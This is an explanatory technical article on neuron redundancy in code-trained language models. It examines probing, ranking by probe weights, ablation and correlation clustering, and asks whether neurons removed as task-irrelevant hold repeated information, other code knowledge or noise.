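# What neurons removed as task-irrelevant contain: repeated information, other knowledge of code, or noise

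## What is being asked about the removed neurons?

A code-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from large collections of source code, often with English comments and descriptions. Programmers use such models to complete code, search it and flag likely bugs. The network represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers. Each position in these lists is a neuron, and the number it holds for a particular input is that neuron's activation. Researchers record activations to study what a model has learned and where. They have found that nearly all of the neurons seem dispensable for any single task.

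Sharma, Hu and colleagues at Iowa State University studied redundant neurons in four code models in *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (2023). Their February 2024 revision, *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, covers seven models and four tasks: labelling code tokens by type, detecting defects, detecting clones (duplicated code), and code search, which here means judging whether an English query fits a snippet. They count 9,984 neurons in every model. By ranking neurons by importance, they could keep between 9 and 489 on the tasks other than code search, and the test score fell by about three points at worst. Code search needed more, from 429 to 1,497. They report that over 95% of neurons can be removed without significant loss. This is true of most runs, but ranking alone removed only 85% in the least favourable ones.

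The kept set is the neurons that a selection method retains for a task, and the removed set is all the others. For most models and tasks, the removed set has more than nine thousand neurons, and the experiment does not show what they contain. Small kept sets are not limited to models of code, since BERT and RoBERTa, two of the seven models, were pretrained only on English and were reduced about as much as the rest.

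### Thirteen lists of 768

In each of the seven models, an embedding layer turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into 768 numbers, and twelve further layers each produce a new list of 768. Counting each number as a neuron gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons per model. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) counted BERT's neurons this way in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, and the Iowa group adapted their procedure to code.

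The total counts the same 768 coordinates at each of thirteen layers, which affects how impressive the percentages are. Keeping one whole layer and dropping the other twelve already removes 92.3% of the neurons. Dalvi and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers of BERT are very similar, which they interpret as the encoded information changing gradually from layer to layer. Some repetition is therefore expected just from counting neurons this way.

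For token labelling, the 9,984 numbers belong to one token. For the other tasks, they belong to a special token that stands for the whole snippet, and the researchers first fine-tune the model (train it further) on each task. Defect detection and clone detection therefore use separate copies of a model with somewhat different weights, and a given neuron may have a different function in each copy.

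### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from neuron activations. Sharma and colleagues run code through a model, keeping its weights fixed, and store the activations. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight for each class and adds up the weighted activations. Finally, they fit more probes on subsets of the neurons and compare the probes' scores.

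The oracle accuracy is the accuracy of the probe trained on all neurons. The name is misleading because it suggests an upper limit, and probes trained on fewer neurons sometimes do better. For example, a probe trained on 49 of BERT's neurons labelled 79.3% of Java tokens correctly, compared with 74.6% for the probe trained on all of them.

A probe can also score well for a bad reason. If the same words turn up in the training and the test data, it may simply learn which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. For every word in the vocabulary they draw a label at random and attach it to each occurrence of that word. These labels have no grammar behind them, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

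$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an earlier English model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did almost the same on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the property is there.

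Source code is especially prone to this problem because so much of it repeats. Sharma and colleagues first got 99% accuracy on token labelling with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and about 77% on its control task. They then removed tokens whose label never varies, such as the equals sign, and reduced the overlap between training and test data. For CodeBERT on Java, accuracy fell to 86% on token labelling and 15% on the control task. Without this filtering, a few neurons might be as accurate as all 9,984 merely because a few are enough to recognise an equals sign.

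### The question and its candidate answers

In one sentence in section 5.3.1 of the 2023 version, Sharma and colleagues ask what is in the neurons they eliminated as irrelevant to the task. They offer three possibilities: repeated information, other knowledge of code, or noise.

- The neurons may contain repetitive information. The authors think correlation clustering, which groups neurons whose activations rise and fall together, could check this "to some extent", and they mention more advanced similarity measures.
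- They may contain "information about other aspects of code for generalizability". Here the suggested means are better traceability, which is the linking of single neurons to recognisable properties such as "number" or "string", and a closer look at how the important neurons are distributed.
- They may contain noise. For this the authors propose no check and cite a 2023 study by Rabin and colleagues. By their own description, that study gave code models nonsensical labels to see how far the models memorise. This is noise in the training data, and whether any of it settles in particular neurons is a further matter.

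In this literature, "redundant" has a wider meaning than usual. Dalvi and colleagues count neurons as redundant for a task if they duplicate other neurons or are irrelevant to that task. The headline's "95% redundant" therefore means that a probe does about as well without those neurons. They could contain repeated information, other knowledge of code, or noise.

As worded, the answers are too loose to test. Almost any neuron will overlap a little with some other neuron, and almost any neuron will look noisy to someone with the wrong task in hand. A sharper version starts from a single removed neuron with activation $a(x)$ on input $x$, and writes $k(x)$ for the activations of the whole kept set. Let $f$ be the best available predictor of the neuron from the kept set. Then

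$$a(x) = f(k(x)) + e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is whatever the prediction misses. Each explanation becomes a claim about one of these parts.

*Repeated information* is the part $f(k(x))$. Its share of the neuron's variance is $1 - \mathrm{Var}(e)/\mathrm{Var}(a)$, measured on code not used to fit $f$. The explanation is false for a neuron if, on new code, no predictor does better than always guessing the neuron's average.

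*Other code knowledge* is whatever in $e(x)$ helps a probe on a different task, or on the same task with unfamiliar code, when the probe receives it in addition to the kept set. The explanation is false if adding $e(x)$ helps in none of these cases. Researchers can't test every possible task, so in practice they have to choose a list beforehand, and their conclusion applies only to that list.

*Noise* is whatever in $e(x)$ helps on no task. A single task on which all of $e(x)$ is useful would refute the claim that $e(x)$ contains noise. Testing cannot fully prove that claim, because the list of tasks may omit one on which the supposed noise helps. A claim of noise is therefore always more provisional than a claim of repetition.

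These definitions are relative to the kept set, so a neuron may repeat what one set carries and add a good deal to another. They also divide up a neuron's activity, so one neuron can fall under all three. Suppose the kept set predicts 70% of a neuron's variance, and the remaining 30% contains a faint signal for whether a variable is ever used again, along with fluctuation that is no use for any task. This neuron doesn't fit any single category, so the useful question is how much of each it contains. Share of variance is still a poor guide to importance, because the faint signal might account for 2% of the variance and be the model's only record of whether the variable is used again.

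### Withholding a neuron and deleting it

All the results so far come from withholding activations from a probe, without changing the model itself. The model computes all 9,984 activations as usual, and the researcher gives the probe only some of them. A kept neuron in layer 7 therefore still gets its value from computations in layers 0 to 6, which may involve any number of removed neurons. If a probe succeeds with nine neurons, those nine carry enough information for the task once the whole model has run, but the model may still need the others to compute those nine values.

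Deleting, or ablating, a neuron means setting its value to zero or to its mean while the model runs, so that everything downstream uses the altered value. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) distinguishes between probing to find neurons that have learned a concept and ablating to test which neurons the model's performance depends on.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) set neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a large code-writing model, and tested it on programming problems in five languages. When they zeroed the 27,086 neurons (0.589% of the total) that their importance score rated highly across all the languages, the model solved nothing in any language. That may not be surprising, given how they chose the neurons. But zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons also cut the scores by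 between 49% and 69%, with Python falling from 76.8% of problems solved to 30.5%. Random deletions of around 0.03% or 0.04% of the neurons did little harm.

One probe works without 95% of its inputs, while removing 0.6% of another model's neurons eliminates half its ability or more. These results don't contradict each other, and they aren't really comparable, because writing a working program is much harder than sorting snippets into two classes, and the models differ in size and type. But the contrast does show that "95% can be eliminated" doesn't measure how much of a running model is idle.

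Dalvi and colleagues used their method to build a part-of-speech tagger from BERT that needs less computation. They cut the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million by not running the upper layers. They then selected 300 of the remaining 2,304 neurons, which made the classifier on top smaller but did not change the computation needed to run the model. The whole procedure lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 93.9%.

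### Two things called a neuron

The studies also differ in what they remove. For Dalvi and colleagues, and for the Iowa group, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, mean a unit inside the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In the Llama models they study, the block turns its input $\tilde{h}$ into an output $h$ as follows:

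$$h = \big(\phi(\tilde{h}W_1) \otimes \tilde{h}W_3\big)\,W_2$$

$W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are learned weight matrices, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and $\otimes$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron here is one entry of $\phi(\tilde{h}W_1)$, and it counts as active when its value is above zero. To remove a neuron, Kargaran and colleagues set that value or the corresponding weights to zero. They then measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text in each language.

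The final multiplication by $W_2$ connects the two senses of "neuron". Each coordinate of the output is a weighted sum over all the units in the block, so each unit contributes to every coordinate for which its weight is nonzero. A finding about one sort of neuron therefore doesn't carry over to the other. If 95% of the output coordinates add nothing for a probe, the units that produced them may still contribute to the remaining 5%. Yin and colleagues use the word even more broadly, to include units in the attention modules, where information passes between tokens. From here on, "neuron" means a coordinate of a layer's output unless the text says feed-forward unit.

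### What depends on the answer

Someone who wants only one task done and keeps the full model running doesn't need to know what the removed neurons contain, because a small probe works equally well whether they hold copies, other knowledge or noise. *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models* (Sharma, 2024), a thesis at Iowa State, uses the selection method in a pipeline for transfer learning, which is the reuse of a trained model on a new task. Such a pipeline is safe in all three cases, as long as it goes back to the full model and selects a new set of neurons to keep for each task.

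What the removed neurons contain matters once someone saves only the kept neurons, or deletes the others from the model and releases the rest. If the removed neurons repeated information held elsewhere, little is lost, although later layers that used them will need retraining to get the same information from other neurons. If they were noise, even less is lost, and a classifier trained on few examples may improve without them. But if they held other knowledge of code, the smaller model will pass the test used to choose which neurons to remove, then fail on a new task or on code from an unfamiliar project. The original test can't detect this loss, because those neurons made no difference to its results.

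## How is a neuron judged irrelevant, and why does the verdict not say what it holds?

Most counts of removed neurons come from one ranking method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) devised it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* for translation and language models of an older design than BERT's. The same group applied it to BERT two years later, and Sharma and colleagues then applied it to code models. The method scores each neuron by the weight a probe gives it. A low weight can mean that the neuron repeats information from a better neuron, carries some other property of the input, or holds only noise.

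### Training, ranking and retraining

The probe is again a logistic regression on stored activations. For a word $x_i$ with correct label $l_i$ and activations $z_i$, it computes the probability of any label $l$ from that label's list of weights $\theta_l$:

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

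$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The other two terms are penalties on the weights, together called elastic-net regularisation. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights and drives many of them to zero. The L2 penalty adds up their squares, so one large weight adds more to the penalty than two weights half its size, and correlated neurons tend to share the weight. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because L1 alone tends to pick one neuron from a correlated group and drop the others. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), the same team justifies the choice by noting that neurons work in groups. They found that information about verbs is distributed over many neurons, while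 a few are enough for interjections.

To rank the neurons, the algorithm sorts them by absolute weight for each label and selects the top ones until they account for a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight. It pools the neurons selected for all the labels into a list, then adds newly selected neurons to the end as it raises the percentage.

Finally, the researchers train new probes on more and more neurons from the top of the list. They stop when a probe's accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the oracle accuracy, and the neurons it used are the kept set.

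### How many neurons BERT and XLNet need

In their 2020 study, Dalvi and colleagues required the kept set of neurons to reach at least 97% of the oracle accuracy. They tested BERT and XLNet, which has as many layers and coordinates as BERT but a different training objective.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Neurons kept, BERT | Neurons kept, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | a word's part of speech | 290 | 280 |
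| SEM | a word's semantic category | 330 | 290 |
| CCG | a word's detailed grammatical category | 330 | 690 |
| Chunking | the phrase a word belongs to | 750 | 660 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence is positive or negative | 30 | 70 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are equivalent | 190 | 170 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 30 | 90 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 40 | 20 |
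| QQP | whether two questions are the same | 10 | 20 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 320 | 400 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 290 | 300 |

In a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, ten neurons are enough to do the task with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for all 9,984. The fine-tuning makes this result less surprising. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that a network trained this way learns to form a few high-level features of the whole sentence, whereas tagging needs knowledge about every word.

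They also think that harder tasks need more neurons, but the counts only loosely support this. BERT needs 330 neurons for CCG, which has 1,272 possible labels, and 750 for chunking, which has 22. Chance probably affects some of the counts too. The RTE test set has only 277 sentence pairs, so the gap between the kept set's 68.6% and the oracle's 69.7% is about three pairs.

Dalvi and colleagues looked for "only one minimal set of neurons that suffice the purpose", so their result does not show whether some of the neurons outside that set could do the same job.

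An experiment in Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 paper suggests that neurons ranked as irrelevant to a task often still hold information useful for it. In an English-to-French translation model with about 2,000 neurons, the researchers took the 10% that ranked lowest for part-of-speech tagging. The existing probe labelled 15.8% of words correctly when given only these neurons. A new probe trained on them reached 80.6%, compared with 89.1% for the top 10% and 93.5% for all neurons. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising individual words, since guessing each word's most frequent tag gives 91.6%, but the lowest-ranked neurons still held substantial information.

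### Six artificial neurons

A constructed example shows how different the low-ranked neurons can be. Let $s$ and $u$ be two independent properties of a token, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For instance, $s$ could be whether the token is a variable name, and $u$ whether it is inside a loop. The task is to predict $s$ from six neurons.

| Neuron | Activation | Share of variance that A predicts | What the rest consists of |
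|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s$ | 100% | nothing |
| B | $s$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 80% | noise |
| C | $u$ | 0% | $u$ |
| D | noise | 0% | noise |
| M | $(s+u)/\sqrt{2}$ | 50% | $u$ |
| P | $s \times u$ | 0% | whether $s$ and $u$ agree |

A sparse probe, trained to the end with the L1 penalty alone, keeps A. It gives the other five a weight of zero or close to it, for different reasons:

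- B contains the answer, but A contains it without the noise.
- C is unrelated to $s$.
- D is unrelated to anything.
- M contains $s$ as well, but mixed with an equal amount of $u$, which would disturb the prediction.
- P averages zero whether $s$ is +1 or −1, so a probe that only adds up weighted activations can't use it. Yet multiplying P by C gives $s$ exactly.

Only A is kept, and the five removed neurons look alike by their weights. But by the definitions in the previous section, B is mostly repeated information and D is all noise. If some other task depends on $u$, then C is entirely other knowledge, and M is half repeated information and half other knowledge. P would also help on that task, but only with a probe that can multiply, because A times P equals $u$.

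M is also a simple case of superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping groups of neurons, so one neuron carries part of more than one feature. A possible real example is neuron 256 in layer 1 of UniXcoder, one of the code models that Sharma and colleagues studied. The five words that activate it most strongly are 200, 201, 100, 111 and "print". They call it a "number neuron", but say it may respond to more than one class or reflect a noisy pattern. If a neuron carries several features, a probe for one task can show at most that the neuron isn't needed for that task.

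### How the penalties divide the weight

Suppose B were an exact copy of A and the probe needed a combined weight of 10. The L1 penalty would be $10\lambda_1$ however the two neurons split the weight. The L2 penalty would be $100\lambda_2$ if A had all of it and $50\lambda_2$ if each had 5, so it is lowest when the split is even.

B's noise makes it less useful than a copy, but L2 still gives it a share. The logistic loss has no simple formula for the weights, but squared error does. With only A and B as inputs and only the L2 penalty, the ratio of the weights is

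$$\frac{w_B}{w_A} = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2 + 0.25}$$

where 0.25 is the variance of B's noise. At $\lambda_2 = 1$, B gets 80% of A's weight and looks important. At $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$, it gets practically none. B contains the same information in both cases.

In practice, researchers use 0.00001 for both penalties. Dalvi and colleagues chose this value in 2018 after trying a grid of penalties on English part-of-speech tagging, because it barely lowered accuracy, from 94.0% without any penalty to 93.4%. They kept the value for BERT, and Sharma and colleagues adopted it as the default for code. But the 2018 choice was based on accuracy, which can stay the same while the weights change a great deal.

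For the artificial neurons, $\sqrt{2}\,M - C = s$, so the probe can get $s$ from M and C without using A, or it can combine the two routes. One probe might give A a weight of 10 and the others zero, while another might give A 7.5, M about 3.5 and C −2.5. Their predictions are identical on every input, and with penalties of 0.00001 their losses differ by only about 0.0002. C ranks third in the second probe, although it has no information about $s$, because its weight cancels the $u$ in M. A neuron's weight, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether the neuron holds the property.

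With differences this small, the sample of data, the starting weights and the length of training can all affect the ranking. In the 2023 version of their token-labelling task, Sharma and colleagues fitted 39,936 weights (9,984 for each of four classes) to 20,004 tokens. They trained for ten passes in batches of 128, or about 1,570 small updates. Short training tends to split weight between A and B. If all the weights start at zero, A and B begin with the same gradient, so their weights grow together, and a probe that stops early gives B nearly as much weight as A. Training the probe several times, from different starting weights and on different samples of code, would show how much of a ranking is stable.

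### Good probes and good rankings

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticizes the usual procedure for testing the neuron ranking and the probe at the same time. If a probe does well with 50 neurons, the ranking may have picked the right neurons, or the probe may be good at using mediocre ones.

To separate the two, they paired probes with rankings from other methods. They used the linear probe of Linguistic Correlation Analysis and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's activations follow a bell curve. The Gaussian probe's ranking is built by adding, at each step, the neuron that helps the probe most. They also tried each ranking in reverse, along with a random one. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, thirteen grammatical attributes such as gender and tense,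 and three layers of a multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better, partly by memorising words, as its low selectivity indicates. In other cases it failed because few of the useful neurons had values that followed a bell curve. Even the linear probe did better on small sets with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own. Each probe usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse, so the rankings contain some information, but the size of a kept set also depends partly on the probe.

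Antverg and Belinkov also found that the ranking algorithm is flawed because it gives each label an equal number of places. If ten neurons matter for one label and two for another, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead sorted the neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels.

Their main reply is a ranking that needs no probe. For each label $z$ they compute $q(z)$, the average activations of all words with that label. Each neuron's score is then the sum of the differences between these averages, over pairs of labels:

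$$r = \sum_{z, z'} \lvert q(z) - q(z') \rvert$$

For the artificial neurons, with the single pair $s = +1$ and $s = -1$, A and B both score 2, M scores 1.41, and C, D and P score 0. This "probeless" ranking scores each neuron separately, so B's score isn't lowered for repeating A. B's noise doesn't lower its score either. Because C, D and P all score 0, the ranking can't distinguish knowledge of $u$ from pure noise.

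### Information the model holds but does not use

Antverg and Belinkov also object that probes find information the model has encoded, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they changed activations as the model ran and checked which word it then predicted.

In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be set to zero without changing the output, and the choice of ranking made little difference. A second test shifted the activations towards the average for a different label, for example from masculine to feminine. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking made only 1% wrong.

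A model may therefore use neurons that a researcher can zero without harm. One possible reason is that zero often lies between a neuron's average activations for the two genders, so the remaining 718 neurons still indicate the right gender.

The Gaussian ranking, the best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests, was generally the weakest here, and the probeless ranking went from last to first. For grammatical number in Spanish, shifting the probeless ranking's top 80 neurons in layer 12 produced the right word in the wrong number 40% of the time. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. A removed set may therefore include neurons that the model uses for the property the probe was predicting.

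### The criterion and the data

When engineers delete neurons to make models cheaper to run, different criteria also select different neurons. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning* (Jing, Kang and colleagues, 2026) deletes 4,338 of the 18,944 feed-forward neurons in each of the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The baseline criterion multiplies the average size of a neuron's outgoing weights by its typical activation (the root mean square) and deletes the neurons with the lowest scores.

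The new criterion compares long and short correct solutions to the same problem. It first deletes units that are more active in the long solutions, on the assumption that they contribute to unnecessary reasoning, and then uses the baseline score to choose the rest. With the same number of deletions and the same calibration data (the text used to compute the scores), the new criterion changed 6,456 of the 121,464 deletions, or 5.3%. The units it singled out had a median percentile of 46 on the baseline score, which is about average. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, both pruned models solved 85.7%, but the average reasoning was 735 tokens long with the new criterion, compared with 799 with the baseline.

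The calibration data can matter much more. Jing and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which pruning Qwen3-8B by a standard criterion, computed on prompts alone, cut its accuracy on AIME competition problems from 61.4% to 2.2%. When Jiang and colleagues computed the criterion on the original model's own responses, and weighted them by the damage that pruning causes, the pruned model reached 25.7%. The weighting changed along with the text, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the units that looked dispensable on prompts must have included many that the model needed to write its answers.

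## What can correlation clustering detect?

Correlation clustering compares neurons with each other without reference to any task, unlike the probe-based rankings. Dalvi and colleagues used it on BERT and XLNet to measure what they call "general redundancy", which is repetition that exists whatever the task. Sharma and colleagues later ran the same procedure on code models.

### The algorithm

The researchers record every neuron's activations on the same tokens. For two neurons with activations $x_i$ and $y_i$ and averages $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the Pearson correlation is

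$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\mu_x)(y_i-\mu_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\mu_x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\mu_y)^2}}$$

The correlation between two neurons is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of one neuron's variance that a linear prediction from the other explains. With 9,984 neurons, there are about 49.8 million pairs to compare.

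The distance between two neurons is $1 - |r_{xy}|$, where $r_{xy}$ is their correlation. Because of the absolute value, two neurons with a perfect negative correlation count as identical. This suits probing, since a probe can flip the sign of a weight, but it may be wrong for other purposes. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), for example, looks for parts of a feed-forward block that are safe to remove. It compares the parts' contributions to the model's loss and counts only positive correlations as redundancy, because opposite contributions can't replace each other.

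At the start, each neuron is a cluster of its own. The algorithm then keeps merging the two closest clusters. Under average linkage, the distance between clusters $G$ and $H$ is the average over all pairs with one neuron in each:

$$d(G,H) = \frac{1}{|G|\,|H|}\sum_{x \in G}\sum_{y \in H}\big(1-|r_{xy}|\big)$$

Merging stops when no two clusters are closer than the clustering threshold. Dalvi and colleagues then pick one neuron at random from each cluster and train a probe on only those neurons. They also tried two other clustering algorithms, k-means and DBSCAN, and saw no noticeable difference in the clusters.

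### Results on BERT and XLNet

At a threshold of 0.7, clustering keeps an average of 1,488 BERT neurons across the eleven tasks and removes the other 85%. The average score is 88.2%, compared with 88.3% when all neurons are used.

This method can compress XLNet and BERT about equally. Dalvi and colleagues report that 92% of XLNet's neurons can be removed without loss, and they describe this as a higher reduction than BERT's 85%, but the two figures average over different tasks. XLNet's figure comes from the four tagging tasks, where it keeps 830 neurons on average, while BERT's covers all eleven tasks. BERT keeps 792 neurons on the tagging tasks alone, also a 92% reduction, and XLNet keeps about 1,514 over all eleven, also an 85% reduction.

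Dalvi and colleagues also found that, at a threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters lie within one layer or in neighbouring layers. They don't state whether this figure includes clusters with a single neuron, which lie within one layer automatically. The architecture probably explains part of the result. Each layer of BERT adds its result to its input, so a coordinate tends to resemble the same coordinate one layer earlier. If each coordinate formed one cluster across the layers, there would be 768 clusters. The number on the tagging tasks is roughly that, and it hardly changes between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, going from about 792 to 758. Much of the 85% might then come from counting each coordinate thirteen times, although they don't report which coordinates share a cluster.

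The amount of correlation varies a lot between models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found 907,352 pairs of feed-forward units with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 in Phi-2, but only 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. Pair counts exaggerate the number of removable units, because one group of 1,350 nearly identical units would produce about as many pairs as Phi-2 has. Clustering avoids this by counting the group once.

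### What a threshold means

A threshold such as 0.7 is a distance, so a higher threshold lets less similar groups merge. The table gives the weakest average correlation at which two groups can merge, along with the results for BERT.

| Threshold | Lowest average absolute correlation between merging groups | Variance shared by a pair at that value | BERT neurons kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
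| 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 49% | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 9% | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4% | 1,050 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 659 | 72.5% |

*Supernodes and Halos* gives the information shared by two quantities that jointly follow a normal distribution as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is their correlation. A pair with a correlation of 0.9 shares about 1.2 bits, while a pair at 0.3 shares about 0.07 bits. At a threshold of 0.7, the last groups to merge may therefore share very little information.

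Most merges happen well before the threshold reaches 0.7, at least on the tagging tasks. Each merge removes one neuron, so the counts at each threshold show how similar the groups were when they merged. For part-of-speech tagging, clustering at 0.7 removes 9,192 of BERT's neurons. A threshold of 0.3, which only merges groups with an average correlation of at least 0.7, already removes 7,428 of them (81%). This is decent evidence that many of BERT's neurons overlap heavily. The evidence is weaker for the fine-tuned copies of BERT. On RTE, one of the sentence tasks, only 37% of the removals happen by 0.3.

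The preserved accuracy is much weaker evidence. It shows that enough information for the task survived, which can happen even if the dropped neurons weren't copies of anything. At a threshold of 0.9, groups may merge with a correlation of only 0.1, or about 1% shared variance, which is too weak for their neurons to count as copies. Yet a probe on the 443 remaining neurons tags parts of speech with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all 9,984. Part-of-speech information is presumably spread so widely that most large samples of neurons contain enough of it.

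Dalvi and colleagues' results for single layers suggest the same. The 768 neurons of BERT's layer 6, chosen without regard to correlation, do at least as well on all four tagging tasks as the 789 to 795 neurons that clustering keeps at 0.7. On chunking, for example, layer 6 scores 94.9% and the clustered neurons score 94.1%, so the clustered set's accuracy can't be credited to the clusters.

Knowing how much correlation to expect by chance would also help. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) measures correlations between neurons in separately trained models, then subtracts a baseline measured against a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer. The rotation mixes the neurons together while preserving the layer's overall information. Dalvi and colleagues use no such baseline, so it's unclear whether an average correlation of 0.3 in BERT is higher than it would be for arbitrary mixtures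 of its neurons.

### Clustering the six artificial neurons

For the six artificial neurons, every correlation can be worked out exactly. A is the property $s$, B is $s$ with noise, C is the property $u$, D is noise, M is an equal mix of $s$ and $u$, and P is their product. D and P have zero correlation with everything, and so do A and B with C. The other correlations are:

- A and B: $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.894$, a distance of 0.106
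- A and M, and also C and M: $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, a distance of 0.293
- B and M: about 0.632, a distance of 0.368

A and B are closest, so they merge at 0.11. M is as close to A as it is to C, but A is now in a cluster with B, and M's average distance to that cluster is 0.33. M therefore merges with C at 0.29. The distance between the two pairs is then

$$\frac{1 + 0.293 + 1 + 0.368}{4} \approx 0.67$$

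where the two ones are the distances from A and B to C. D and P stay alone at any threshold below 1.

At a threshold of 0.5, the clusters are {A, B}, {C, M}, {D} and {P}. A linear probe can still recover both $s$ and $u$ with an accuracy of about 98% or better whichever neurons the random draw keeps, so the removed neurons were repeated information in this case. For instance, if the draw keeps A and M, then $\sqrt{2}\,M - A$ gives $u$ exactly.

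At 0.7, the two pairs have merged, and the draw keeps only one of their four neurons, together with D and P. The outcome depends entirely on which one it is:

| Neuron kept from {A, B, C, M} | Linear probe's accuracy on $s$ | Linear probe's accuracy on $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% |
| B | about 98% | 50% |
| M | 75% | 75% |
| C | 50% | 100% |

B is wrong when its noise outweighs $s$, which happens about 2% of the time. M is zero whenever $s$ and $u$ differ, so a probe on it is at chance in half of the cases. C alone predicts $s$ only at chance, but it is the only neuron that contains $u$ and nothing else. If A is drawn, the kept neurons give a linear probe no information about $u$. Someone who tested only $s$ would still see perfect accuracy with half the neurons gone, and might wrongly conclude that the other three were copies.

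A and C share a cluster even though their correlation is zero, because M correlates with both. Average linkage limits only the average distance between the groups that merge, although Dalvi and colleagues describe the threshold as controlling the maximum distance between any two points in a cluster. In this example, A and C are at a distance of 1 but end up in the same cluster at a threshold of 0.7. Sharing a cluster is therefore not enough to show that a neuron repeats information, and a researcher would also have to check its correlation with the neuron that was kept.

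BERT has over a thousand clusters at this threshold, so one unlucky draw matters less than it does here. Repeating the random draw and testing on several tasks would show how much the draw matters.

### Knowledge and noise look the same

Suppose again that a sparse probe for $s$ has kept only A. The other neurons' correlations with A are evidence that most of B and half of M are repeated information.

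But C and D both have zero correlation with A, so the correlations don't distinguish the neuron that holds $u$ from the one that holds only noise. A low correlation with the kept set is evidence against repetition, but it doesn't show, at any threshold, whether a neuron holds noise or other knowledge of code. Telling C from D requires a task on which C is useful, and correlation clustering doesn't involve any tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead groups feed-forward units that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then tests the groups by ablation.

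When clustering is used to choose which neurons to keep, it also keeps those that contain only independent noise, because each correlates with no other neuron and so forms its own cluster. In the example at 0.7, D is always kept, whereas C has a three-in-four chance of being removed. The 85% of BERT's neurons that clustering removes therefore can't be mostly independent noise. They could still include noise that many neurons share, which would produce correlations as readily as useful information does.

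### Information that pairs of neurons miss

A neuron can repeat the information in other neurons without being very similar to any one of them. If a method keeps A and C, then M is entirely repeated information, because $M = (A + C)/\sqrt{2}$. But M's correlation with each of them is only 0.71, so either one alone predicts half of its variance. The correlations are lower when more neurons are combined. A neuron that is the sum of 100 independent, equally variable neurons has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them, so any one of them predicts just 1% of its variance, even though all 100 together predict all of it.

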